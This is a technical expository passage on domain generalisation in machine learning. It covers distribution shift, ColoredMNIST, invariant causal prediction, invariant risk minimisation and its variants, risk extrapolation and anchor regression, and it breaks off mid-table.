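# Domain generalisation by invariance and by models of shift, and whether it gives guarantees

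## Prediction in conditions not seen during training

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a predictor on data from several sets of conditions so that it also works under conditions from which no data were available. In a standard example, a laboratory trains a classifier to detect tumours using labelled images of lymph-node tissue from a few hospitals, and another hospital then runs it on its own slides. The biology of the disease is the same there, but the new hospital may stain its slides by a different protocol, scan them on a different machine and treat a different mix of patients, so the classifier may be less accurate than it was at the first hospitals. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets for studying such changes, including tumour images from five hospitals (Camelyon17-WILDS), wildlife photographs from 323 camera positions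 and satellite images from 23 countries.

A pathology image carries information about the hospital as well as the disease. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) tested 20 pathology foundation models, which are large networks, trained on unlabelled slides, that turn each image into a list of numbers for other classifiers to use. Using only those numbers, a simple vote among the most similar images recovered the hospital with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 0.91 to 1.00, and distinguished tumour from normal tissue at 0.93 to 0.99. The hospital information is harmless by itself, but if one hospital contributes mostly malignant cases and another mostly benign ones, a classifier can do well in training by recognising the hospital. An earlier study of ten such models, *Current Pathology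 Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), traced mistakes about cancer type to images of other classes from the same hospital.

### The problem statement

A domain, also called an environment, is one set of conditions under which someone collects data, with its own probability distribution over inputs and labels. Here each hospital is a domain. Write $e$ for a domain, $(X^e, Y^e)$ for an input and label drawn from it, $f$ for a predictor and $\ell$ for a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The risk of $f$ in domain $e$ is its expected loss there:

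$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\,].$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is simply the error rate. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data from all the training domains and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pool. Domain generalisation has a different target. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, and Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, both state it as a worst-case problem:

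$$\min_{f}\ \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f).$$

The learner has data only from a finite set of training domains $\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}$, but the worst-case risk is the maximum over a larger set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ that contains them. If a classifier has an error rate of 2% at three training hospitals and 30% at a fourth, unseen hospital, its worst-case risk is 30%, and the learner cannot discover this by collecting more data from the first three.

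The difficulty of the problem depends on which conditions $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains. Robey and colleagues take it to be the set of all possible hospitals. Arjovsky and colleagues begin with every condition one could observe or imagine, including one with the Sun switched off, and then restrict the set to changes that preserve the average relation between the label and its causes. Judging predictors by their worst case is also a choice. Koh and colleagues typically use average error on the test domains, which is less demanding when there are many of them.

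Domain adaptation is a related problem with an easier starting point, because the learner has some data from the target domain. Even unlabelled slides from the new hospital would show how it stains them, and the laboratory could adjust for the difference. In domain generalisation the new hospital is an unseen domain, so the learner has no data from it, labelled or unlabelled. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) give a practical reason for studying domain generalisation. Rural populations could use diagnostic tools developed with data from well-funded research hospitals, but often lack such data themselves. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, a labelled sample from the target domain does not reduce the amount of data needed from the training domains until the sample is nearly large enough to learn from alone.

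### Three ways in which domains differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on. Three kinds are common, and they differ in which part of the joint distribution of inputs and labels stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the frequency of different inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. For example, if a hospital buys a scanner that renders slides slightly bluer, bluish images become common, but any particular image is as likely to show tumour as it was before. A classifier can still fail under this kind of shift, because a network trained without bluish images may give any output for one. The theory of Robey and colleagues covers only covariate shift.

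In concept shift, the probability of a label given the input changes. Suppose one hospital uses the bluish scanner for its cancer ward, so an image with a blue cast is likely to show a tumour, while another uses it for routine screening, where such an image is unlikely to show one. The same image then calls for different predictions at the two hospitals.

In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. Suppose a cell pattern appears in 80% of tumour images and 10% of healthy ones at every hospital. If half of a hospital's images contain tumour, an image with the pattern contains tumour with probability 0.40/0.45, or about 89%. If only a tenth do, the probability is 0.08/0.17, or about 47%. Label shift therefore usually also changes the probability of the label given the input, and when it does, it is a special case of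 concept shift by the definitions above. It is a mild case because a learner who knew the new label frequencies could correct for them exactly.

### ColoredMNIST

A small artificial dataset makes the conflict between average and worst-case performance easy to compute. Arjovsky and colleagues built it to test invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for features on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of grey images of handwritten digits, and made each example in three steps:

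1. Give the image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 25%. The result is the final label.
3. Colour the image red for label 1 and green for label 0, but swap the colour with a probability that depends on the domain: 10% and 20% in the two training domains, 90% in the test domain.

Colour thus agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time, and Robey and colleagues call the domains +90%, +80% and −90%. The digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in all three. Two simple rules have these accuracies:

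| Rule | +90% (training) | +80% (training) | −90% (test) | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict from colour | 90% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Predict from digit | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

ERM favours colour because, when the two training domains are pooled in equal parts, the colour rule is right 85% of the time and the digit rule 75%. Combining the rules does not help. They disagree on about a third of the images, and when they do, colour is right 65% of the time (0.85 × 0.25 against 0.15 × 0.75), so the most accurate rule on the pooled data always follows colour. Colour is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training domains but not in others. When Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network by ERM, it reached 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. The training accuracy is above 85%, the best expected accuracy on new images from those domains,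 which suggests that the network also memorised some of the noisy labels. An identical network given only grey images scored 73.5% in the training domains and 73.0% in the test domain.

No rule can beat 75% in all three domains. In an equal mixture of the +90% and −90% domains, colour agrees with the label exactly half of the time, so it carries no information. Only the digit helps to predict the label, and the best possible accuracy on the mixture is 75%. A rule that beat 75% in both domains would also beat 75% on the mixture, so no such rule exists. A learner who knew about the test domain in advance could reach 90% there by reversing the colour rule, but would then get only 10% in the first training domain.

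ColoredMNIST has a concept shift, because the chance that a red 7 has label 1 is about 96% in the first training domain, 92% in the second and 25% in the test domain. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that this violates their covariate-shift assumption, but they also test their method on ColoredMNIST.

Real slides show a similar but smaller effect. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, built training sets from two hospitals at a time and raised the association between hospital and diagnosis in five steps, from none to complete, keeping the number of slides fixed. The test slides never had this association, so a classifier that recognised only the hospital would score 50%, compared with 10% for the colour rule. Across six foundation models and four cancer datasets, accuracy fell as the association rose, although two models, both trained on images together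 with text, lost little accuracy on one of the breast cancer datasets. A common correction that removes hospital-specific offsets and scales from the features was unreliable, lowering the overall score in 34 of 48 configurations.

### Why nothing follows without assumptions

If the training data contain no image resembling a new input $x$, they can be compatible with two target domains, one in which the correct label of $x$ is 1 and another in which it is 0. The learner has the same training data in either case, so it returns the same predictor, and the label this predictor gives $x$ is wrong in one of the two domains. If a target domain consists entirely of such inputs, and its two possible versions give every input opposite labels, then any predictor's error rates in the two versions add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more. Guessing at random, using a larger training set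 from the same domains or using a better algorithm would not change this.

The argument also applies when the images are familiar. Suppose ColoredMNIST had a second test domain, in which predicting the label from colour is still right 90% of the time, but the digit's relationship to the label is reversed, so predicting from the digit is right only 25% of the time. The training data would be the same for both test domains, so preferring the digit rule requires an assumption about which domains can occur. The training data do contain a hint in favour of the digit rule, because colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, while the digit agrees 75% of the time in both. But a pattern across two domains does not prove anything about a third.

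Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, ask whether a learner that sees every correct label on a finite region of inputs, with no noise, can recover the labelling rule everywhere. Even a short list of candidate rules does not guarantee this if the choice of region is unrestricted. Given three different yes-or-no rules on an infinite set of inputs, at least two must agree at each input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. Someone who reveals those inputs first can supply as many labels as the learner asks for without letting it tell that pair apart. If the order in which regions appear is fixed in advance, the learner can identify the correct rule from a finite list after finitely many steps. Yang and colleagues conclude that a guarantee depends on both the class of rules and the particular split between what the learner sees and what it does not.

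One response is to give a weaker guarantee. Dwork and colleagues discard every rule whose error exceeds a threshold in some training domain, and require the learner's error in the target domain to be at most that of the worst remaining rule, plus a small margin. They can achieve this without assuming any link between the training domains and the target. But on ColoredMNIST, the colour rule is kept at any threshold of 20% or more, so the guarantee allows an error of 90% in the test domain. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee becomes vacuous when the training domains are uninformative.

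The other response is to restrict the set of domains. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) gives a negative result for unrestricted domains. It also gives a positive result, provided there are enough training domains, when the inputs within each class follow a Gaussian distribution in every domain, with the same covariance up to scale. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) instead assumes that the training domains together cover every value of the factors that cause the label. Either restriction might be reasonable for hospitals, but data from the training hospitals alone cannot establish that it holds at a new one.

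### Four meanings of "guarantee"

Papers on domain generalisation use the word "guarantee" for at least four different results. Someone deciding whether to install a classifier at a new hospital would want to know which of these results the method provides.

An *optimality guarantee* is a proof that any solution to the training problem has the lowest, or nearly the lowest, worst-case risk over $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$. Robey and colleagues prove one for model-based domain generalisation, which learns how inputs change between domains and requires predictions to be unaffected by that change. They bound the gap between the optimal value of the problem they can solve with finite data and that of the ideal problem. The gap shrinks with more data, a more flexible network and a stricter invariance requirement. The bound assumes that domains differ only by covariate shift and that the model of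 the change is correct. It does not establish how good the optimum is, and the best available predictor may still perform poorly.

A *convergence guarantee* ensures that, after enough steps, the training algorithm comes close to a solution of the problem it was given. Robey and colleagues also prove one for a procedure that alternates between updating the network and updating the weight on the invariance requirement. Without an optimality guarantee as well, a convergence guarantee implies nothing about performance in unseen domains. For example, an algorithm that provably found the most accurate rule on the pooled ColoredMNIST training data would converge on the colour rule and score 10% in the test domain.

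Some results treat domains as random draws from a larger population and give a *probabilistic guarantee*, a bound that holds with a stated probability over new domains. An example is a bound, with 95% confidence, that at most one new hospital in twenty will have an error rate above 10%. Dwork and colleagues also prove a bound of this kind, for the case where a fixed distribution generates both the training domains and the new ones. Because the guarantee is about the population of hospitals, it does not identify which ones will exceed that error rate, and it does not apply if the next hospital comes from a different population.

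The last is a *certificate*, a proved lower bound on one trained model's performance over every shift in a shift specification. A shift specification is a precise statement, made before deployment, of the shifts that the claim covers. For ColoredMNIST, it could be "any assignment of red and green to the digits, with the shapes unchanged". One can then show the network each of a set of held-out labelled images in both colours and measure the fraction that it classifies correctly both times. Its accuracy on those images cannot fall below that fraction under any colouring, and with a margin for sampling error the bound extends to new images from the same source. The bound is about 75% for the digit rule and zero for the colour rule. This check needs no theory of how the network was trained and no data from the test domain. However, the bound is guaranteed only for shifts in the specification,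 so it would not cover a hospital that changed the shapes as well as the colours.

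## Learning what stays constant across domains

Causal reasoning offers one way to restrict the set of domains. Suppose pathologists at every hospital identify tumours by applying the same criteria to cell shape. A new scanner, a different stain or an older group of patients then changes the slides, but not how cell shape determines the label. A blue cast predicts tumour only as long as the cancer ward uses the bluish scanner, which the hospital could replace. A relation that has held through many different changes probably comes from the process that produces the label, and is more likely than others to hold after the next change.

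A structural equation model makes this argument precise. It is a list of equations, each of which computes one variable from its direct causes and random noise. A new domain corresponds to an intervention, which replaces one or more of the equations. The econometrician Trygve Haavelmo observed in the 1940s that the equation for the label stays the same when the others change. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, proves that if the other equations can change in every possible way, the predictor that uses exactly the direct causes of the label is also the one that is invariant in all domains and the one with the lowest worst-case risk. Any other predictor relies on a variable that some intervention can set to an arbitrary value. If only some of these changes can occur, several predictors may be invariant, and the causal one need not be the most accurate.

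### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the argument into a statistical test. Their method needs a numerical target $Y$, a list of candidate predictors $X$ and data from several domains. It assumes that for some subset $S^*$ of the predictors, the same equation holds in every domain $e$:

$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e .$$

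Here $\gamma^*$ is zero outside $S^*$, and the noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of the predictors in $S^*$ and has the same distribution in every domain. The predictors themselves may have any distribution. The direct causes of $Y$ form such a subset if the domains do not differ in the equation for $Y$ and no hidden variable affects both $Y$ and its causes. The method then has three steps:

1. For every subset $S$ of the predictors, test whether a regression of $Y$ on $S$ has the same coefficients and the same distribution of residuals (the errors it leaves) in every domain.
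2. Keep each subset that the test does not reject at a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 5%.
3. Report the predictors that belong to all of the subsets kept.

One example uses yeast cells, some with a gene knocked out. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in the altered cells than in the others, so the test rejects the empty subset. The difference is no longer significant given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, so the subset containing only that gene passes.

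The confidence statement is that the reported set $\hat S$ contains no false causes with probability at least $1-\alpha$:

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

The proof is short. If the test does not reject $S^*$, the intersection in step 3 lies inside $S^*$. A valid test wrongly rejects $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$, so the intersection lies inside $S^*$ with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. This holds however many subsets are tested, and the experimenter need not know how the domains differ.

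However, the reported set may be empty, and with a single domain it normally is, because the empty subset passes. Peters and colleagues also prove conditions under which the data suffice to find all the causes. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, intervening separately on every variable other than $Y$ is enough, if each is set to a value other than its usual mean. For some causal structures, a single intervention on the right variable is almost always enough.

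These results concern causes and do not bound the risk in an unseen domain. A regression on only some of the causes may not be invariant, and a regression on all of them keeps its error distribution in a new hospital only if the assumption holds there too. The method is also hard to apply to images, because even twenty predictors have about a million subsets to test and individual pixels are not plausible causes of a diagnosis.

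### A linear example

Arjovsky and colleagues use a model with three variables to show what a learner should look for. $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal N(0,s), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal N(0,s), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal N(0,1).$$

Here $\mathcal N(0,s)$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and a variance $s$ that differs by domain. For example, $Y$ could be the severity of a disease, $X_1$ its cause, and $X_2$ a dose that a doctor chose after seeing the severity.

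Least-squares regression predicts $Y$ by combining two estimates, $X_1$ with error variance $s$ and $X_2$ with error variance 1. The best average weights each estimate in proportion to the inverse of its error variance, which gives $1/(s+1)$ for $X_1$ and $s/(s+1)$ for $X_2$.

| Inputs | Weights for any $s$ | $s=10$ | $s=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | $1/(s+1)$ and $s/(s+1)$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |
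| $X_2$ only | $s/(s+\tfrac12)$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same weight in every domain. This invariant predictor has much higher training error than ERM. If the training domains have $s=10$ and $s=20$ and contribute equally, ERM gives $X_1$ a weight of 1/16 and $X_2$ a weight of 15/16, with mean squared errors of 0.92 and 0.96. The invariant predictor has errors of 10 and 20.

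In a domain where the dose depends less closely on severity, so that the noise in $X_2$ has variance 1,000, the ERM predictor has an error of about 879 at $s=10$, while the invariant predictor still has an error of 10. Arjovsky and colleagues also allow domains where $X_2$ is fixed at a million, or at any other value, so every predictor that uses $X_2$ has unbounded worst-case risk. But if the equation for $X_2$ never changes, ERM does better in any domain with $s$ above about 0.88. The equation is the same in both training domains, so the case for using only $X_1$ depends on expecting it to change elsewhere.

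Two existing methods fail to find the invariant predictor here. Minimising the larger of the two training risks is equivalent to minimising some weighted average of them, and every such average gives $X_2$ a weight between 0.909 and 0.952. Invariant causal prediction rejects every subset of variables, even the correct one, because the residuals from regressing on $X_1$ have variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other.

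### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) drops the requirement that residuals have the same distribution. It splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. The representation must be one for which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal E_{\text{train}}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal E_{\text{train}} .$$

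The problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own minimisation. In the linear example, a representation that keeps only $X_1$ satisfies the constraints with $w=1$, but one that keeps both inputs does not. A representation that discards everything also satisfies them, but minimising the sum of risks rules it out because its risk is higher.

For squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers that output probabilities), the condition means that the average label given the features is the same in all training domains. On ColoredMNIST, the digit meets this condition but the colour does not.

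### From two levels to a gradient penalty

Solving the two-level problem directly would require finding a new optimal classifier in every domain each time the representation changes. Arjovsky and colleagues instead replace the problem, in four steps, with a penalised loss called IRMv1.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" first replaces the constraints with a penalty $\lambda\,D(w,\Phi,e)$ that measures how far $w$ is from optimal in domain $e$. This no longer enforces exact invariance, because at any finite $\lambda$ a solution can violate the constraints somewhat if this lowers the risk enough.

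The second step restricts $w$ to linear functions and chooses $D$. An obvious choice is the squared distance between $w$ and the best linear classifier for the domain, but it behaves badly. Suppose the features in the linear example are $X_1$ and $cX_2$. As $c$ shrinks, the best classifier multiplies the second feature by an ever larger number to compensate, so the penalty grows without limit, only to vanish when $c$ is exactly zero. Arjovsky and colleagues instead measure how far $w$ violates the equations that define the least-squares solution:

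$$D_{\text{lin}}(w,\Phi,e)=\big\|\,\mathbb E[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]\,w-\mathbb E[\Phi(X^e)Y^e]\,\big\|^2 .$$

With $w=(1,0)$ this equals $c^2s^2$, which falls smoothly to zero as $c$ does. However, the restriction to linear classifiers means the penalty may be zero for features that are not invariant, because a classifier can be the best linear one in every domain without being the best overall.

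A third step is necessary because the learner can cheat by scale. Dividing the features by 1,000 and multiplying $w$ by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged and shrinks the penalty. The remedy is to fix $w$ at the number 1 and let $\Phi$ be the whole predictor. For linear predictors with a convex loss this loses no invariant predictor. A weight vector $v$ is invariant in the sense of the two-level problem exactly when

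$$v^\top\nabla R^e(v)=0\quad\text{for every training domain } e .$$

In the linear example, let $v=(a,b)$ and $p=a+b$. The condition becomes $s\,(p+b-p^2-b^2)=b^2$. For this to hold at both $s=10$ and $s=20$, $b$ must be 0, and then $a$ must be 0 or 1. Two domains therefore leave only the causal predictor and the zero predictor, which has twice the causal predictor's risk. In general, each domain supplies only one equation, so with thousands of weights and a handful of domains, a large family of predictors can satisfy all the equations. The problem is also non-convex, so the result can depend on where training starts.

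Finally, they write the penalty as a gradient, which extends it from squared error to other losses:

$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal E_{\text{train}}} R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 .$$

The gradient is zero when scaling all of the predictor's outputs slightly up or down by the same factor would not reduce the risk in that domain. This condition is much weaker than the original requirement, which compared $w$ with every other classifier. Outside the linear case, no theorem in the paper connects a small penalty to invariance.

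To see how the penalty works on ColoredMNIST, consider a predictor that gives a probability of 0.85 to the label indicated by the colour. Larger outputs would lower its risk in the domain where colour matches the label 90% of the time, and smaller outputs would lower it in the 80% domain. The gradients are about −0.087 and +0.087, and both add to the penalty. A predictor that gives 0.75 to the label indicated by the digit has a gradient of zero in both domains, but its cross-entropy is higher, so its total loss is lower than the colour-based predictor's only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 19.

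### The first results

On ColoredMNIST, IRMv1 averaged 70.8% accuracy in the training domains and 66.9% in the test domain over ten runs. In the test domain, ERM reached 17.1% and the network that saw only grey images reached 73.0%. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted the frequency of each label against the network's output. The curves for the three domains lay closer together than under ERM but separated at extreme outputs, where there were few images. The IRMv1 network therefore used colour less than the ERM network did, but still used it.

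"Invariant Risk Minimization" also reports simulations of larger versions of the linear example, with ten causes and ten effects of the target and three training domains. Some versions added hidden variables, and some mixed the inputs so that no single input was a cause. IRMv1 estimated the weights of the causes more accurately than ERM in every version, usually by orders of magnitude. Invariant causal prediction rejected most of the inputs, including true causes. The data came from linear equations of the kind IRMv1 assumes, so the experiment tests whether its penalty finds an invariance that exists, not whether real domains share one.

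### When invariance in training extends to all domains

The paper's main theorem concerns linear predictors. The learner sees $d$ inputs $X^e$, which are a linear mixture of two hidden groups of variables, $Z_1^e$ and $Z_2^e$. The target satisfies

$$Y^e=\gamma^\top Z_1^e+\varepsilon^e,$$

where the noise has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1^e$. The variables in $Z_2^e$ may depend on everything else, differently in each domain. Some linear map must recover $Z_1^e$ from the inputs. If $\Phi$ is a linear representation of rank $r$, meaning that it keeps $r$ independent features, the theorem has two conditions on the training domains:

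- There are more than $d-r+d/r$ of them.
- They lie in linear general position. That is, for every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors $\mathbb E[X^eX^{e\top}]\,x-\mathbb E[X^e\varepsilon^e]$, one for each domain, span more than $d-r$ dimensions.

Then any predictor built on $\Phi$ that is invariant in the training domains is invariant in every domain that obeys the equations. To prove this by contradiction, let $x$ be the difference between the weights of the invariant predictor and those of the causal one, and suppose $x$ is not zero. Invariance then requires $\Phi$ to map all the vectors in the second condition to zero. But a matrix of rank $r$ maps only a $(d-r)$-dimensional subspace to zero, and the vectors span more than $d-r$ dimensions.

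The first condition requires many training domains. With 100 inputs, a representation of rank 1 needs more than 199 domains and one of rank 50 needs more than 52, whereas Camelyon17-WILDS has five hospitals in all. The second condition fails only for a set of input covariances that has measure zero, so covariances drawn at random would satisfy it, but real domains may differ in more orderly ways. In the three-variable example, where only $s$ changes, the vectors for $x=(1,-1)$ all lie on one line, so the condition fails for representations of rank 1 however many values of $s$ the learner sees. Two domains are still enough in that example, so the theorem's conditions can also be stricter than necessary.

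In the thesis, Arjovsky proves a result for two domains that covers ColoredMNIST. A hidden cause, such as the digit, determines the label up to random flips. A two-valued effect, such as the colour, copies the label with an error rate that depends on the domain, and the image encodes both without loss. For almost every pair of error rates, a representation must discard the effect if the average label given its features is the same in both training domains. The representation can be any function, but the theorem assumes these averages are exactly equal, and IRMv1 enforces a weaker condition. The thesis also has a theorem for more general nonlinear models, but it requires more than $q/p$ domains for a model with $q$ parameters and $p$ features, so a network with a million parameters and 100 features would need over 10,000 domains. Arjovsky could not show that this theorem's version of general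 position usually holds, and calls the theorem mostly illustrative.

None of these results states that a solution of the two-level problem minimises the worst-case risk. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove this without assuming linearity or a particular causal structure. They divide the input into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and let the set of domains contain every distribution in which the probability of the label given $X_1$ is the same. $X_2$ may relate to the rest in any way. They also define invariance more strictly, so that the whole distribution of the label given the features must agree across domains, and they consider continuous functions only. For squared error, their theorem has four conditions:

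1. Every representation that is invariant across the training domains is invariant across all domains.
2. The training domains together cover all possible values of $X_1$.
3. The representation has more dimensions than $X_1$.
4. The probability density of the label given $X_1$ is continuous.

For classification with cross-entropy, the fourth condition gives way to another: for each value of $X_1$, at least two labels must have positive probability.

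The proof first shows that the best prediction from $X_1$ alone minimises the worst-case risk. If another predictor gains from using $X_2$ in one domain, the set contains a second domain in which $X_2$ is pure noise and that predictor cannot beat the prediction from $X_1$. The proof then shows that a representation invariant across all domains must ignore $X_2$, because otherwise one could construct two domains in which the same features imply different labels. Minimising the training risk over such representations therefore yields the best prediction from $X_1$.

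A user can meet the third condition by choosing a large enough network. The second requires every relevant form of tissue to occur at some training hospital. The classification condition excludes problems in which $X_1$ determines the label with certainty, as a clear image of a tumour might. The first condition is the hardest to meet, since it assumes that the training domains already rule out every false invariance. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that this does not hold in general and leave open which training domains would satisfy it in their setting. They also assume an exact solution of the two-level problem, so the theorem does not cover IRMv1. Researchers have constructed cases with other distributions in which the solution fails to minimise the worst-case risk.

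### What other methods hold equal

Several methods from the same years also look for something constant across the training domains, but they choose a different quantity.

| Method | What it makes equal across domains | A difference between domains that misleads it |
|---|---|---|
| DANN, CORAL | The distribution of the features, or part of it | Label frequencies |
| Conditional feature matching | The distribution of the features within each label | The mix of inputs within a label |
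| V-REx | The risk | The amount of noise in the label |
| IRM, IRM games | The optimal classifier on the features | Too little variation in the spurious features |

*Feature distributions.* In a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), one network learns to identify the domain from the features while another learns features that prevent this. CORAL, short for correlation alignment, matches the covariances of the features. Both come from domain adaptation, and they can do harm when the label frequencies differ. Suppose half of the images contain tumour at one hospital and 90% at another. If the features have the same distribution at both, a classifier must predict tumour equally often at both. One that is perfect at the first hospital predicts it for half of the images at the second, where its accuracy is then at most 60%. (Arjovsky and colleagues, whose example this is, give a limit of 20%,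 which appears to be an arithmetic slip.)

Matching the features separately within each label avoids the problem. It could also solve ColoredMNIST, because the digits have the same distribution in every domain. But if one hospital sees more early tumours than another, the features of their tumour images should differ, and the method would remove this real and harmless difference.

*Risks.* Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalise differences in the risk itself. Their simpler method, V-REx, adds a multiple of the variance of the training risks to their sum. The other, MM-REx, minimises the largest weighted combination of the $m$ training risks, with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative down to a limit $\lambda_{\min}$:

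$$\max_{\sum_e\lambda_e=1,\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}\ \sum_e\lambda_eR^e(f)=(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_eR^e(f)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_eR^e(f).$$

A negative weight extrapolates the trend in risk beyond the training domains. On ColoredMNIST, the colour rule has error rates of 10% and 20% in the two training domains. With $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, the formula gives $3\times20\%-30\%=30\%$, which is the rule's error rate in a domain where colour agrees with the label 70% of the time. The digit rule stays at 25%, so it has the lower value. With $\lambda_{\min}=0$, the formula gives the larger training risk, which is lower for the colour rule (20%) than for the digit rule (25%).

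Equal risks are a poor sign of invariance when some domains are noisier than others. In the three-variable example, the invariant predictor has risks of 10 and 20. The only linear predictor with equal risks is $\hat Y=X_2$, which has a risk of 1 in both domains and relies entirely on the spurious input. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that IRM has the advantage in such cases. Their method has the advantage when the frequency of inputs also changes, because equalising risks makes training focus more on domains where the predictor is weak. They prove that equal risks are sufficient to identify the causal predictor in some settings. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) nevertheless judged in *Risk Variance Penalization* that V-REx lacked theoretical support, and altered its penalty slightly to provide some.

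*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) keeps the aim of IRM but replaces the gradient penalty with a game. Each training domain has its own classifier, and the prediction is the average of them all. The domains take turns updating their classifiers, each to reduce its own risk. At a Nash equilibrium, no domain can reduce its risk by changing only its own classifier. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the averages reached at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. If some classifier $w'$ did better than the average in one of $m$ domains, that domain could choose $m\,w'$ minus the sum of the other classifiers, which would make the average equal to $w'$. The result holds for nonlinear classifiers, which IRMv1 does not handle.

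The theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and Ahuja and colleagues know of no algorithm guaranteed to reach one in games of this kind. In one of their two versions, the classifiers see the whole image. If these classifiers are flexible, they have no equilibrium on ColoredMNIST, because the chance that a red 7 has label 1 differs between the training domains and no single prediction is best for both. Training oscillated between a state that relied heavily on colour and one that did not. Ahuja and colleagues stopped it in the second state, using a threshold chosen by looking at the accuracy curve. The resulting test accuracy of 59.9% is due more to this stopping rule than to the theorem. The other version, which uses a learned representation, reached 49.1%. IRMv1 averaged 62.8% in the same comparison, but with a standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points over ten runs,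 compared with 2.5 in the original IRM paper.

### Anchor regression and shifts of limited size

The worst-case argument for causal predictors allows changes of any size. Real changes are usually limited, and a predictor that ignores every unstable input can then be needlessly inaccurate. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, offer a compromise for linear models. It uses an anchor $A$, a variable such as the hospital or the year that nothing else in the model influences. Let $P_A$ denote the best linear prediction from the anchor. If the anchor is the hospital, $P_A$ of a residual is the average residual at that hospital. For $\gamma>0$ the method chooses the weights

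$$b^\gamma=\arg\min_b\ \mathbb E\big[\big((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y-X^\top b)\big)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\big(P_A(Y-X^\top b)\big)^2\big].$$

The first term is the error within hospitals and the second is the error that differences between hospitals explain. With $\gamma=1$, minimising their sum is ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to making the average error the same in every hospital. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the solution approaches the instrumental-variables estimate from econometrics, which equals the causal weights if the anchor affects $Y$ only through $X$. The method does not need this assumption, because the anchor may also act directly on $Y$ and on hidden variables, as *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) points out.

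The guarantee is an exact equality. In the assumed model, the anchor adds a shift $MA$ to the linear equations, where $M$ is a fixed matrix. Suppose an unseen domain has a different shift $v$, independent of the noise. The loss that $b^\gamma$ minimises is then the largest expected squared error over all shifts that satisfy

$$\mathbb E[vv^\top]\preceq\gamma\,M\,\mathbb E[AA^\top]M^\top .$$

The mean square of the shift in any direction may be at most $\gamma$ times what it was in training. With $\gamma=4$, shifts can be twice as large. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) notes that ordinary least squares also has a guarantee of this kind, for shifts no larger than those in training. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) mentions the practical advantage that the anchor need not be available in the new domain.

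A variant of the three-variable example shows the trade-off. All three noise terms have a variance of 1, and two equally common training domains add +1 and −1 to $X_2$. The weight on $X_2$ is then $1/(2+\gamma)$, and the weight on $X_1$ is $1 - 1/(2+\gamma)$. The last three columns give the mean squared error when a new domain adds 1, 2 or 10 to $X_2$.

| $\gamma$ | Weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 10 |
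|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least squares) | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 11.67 |
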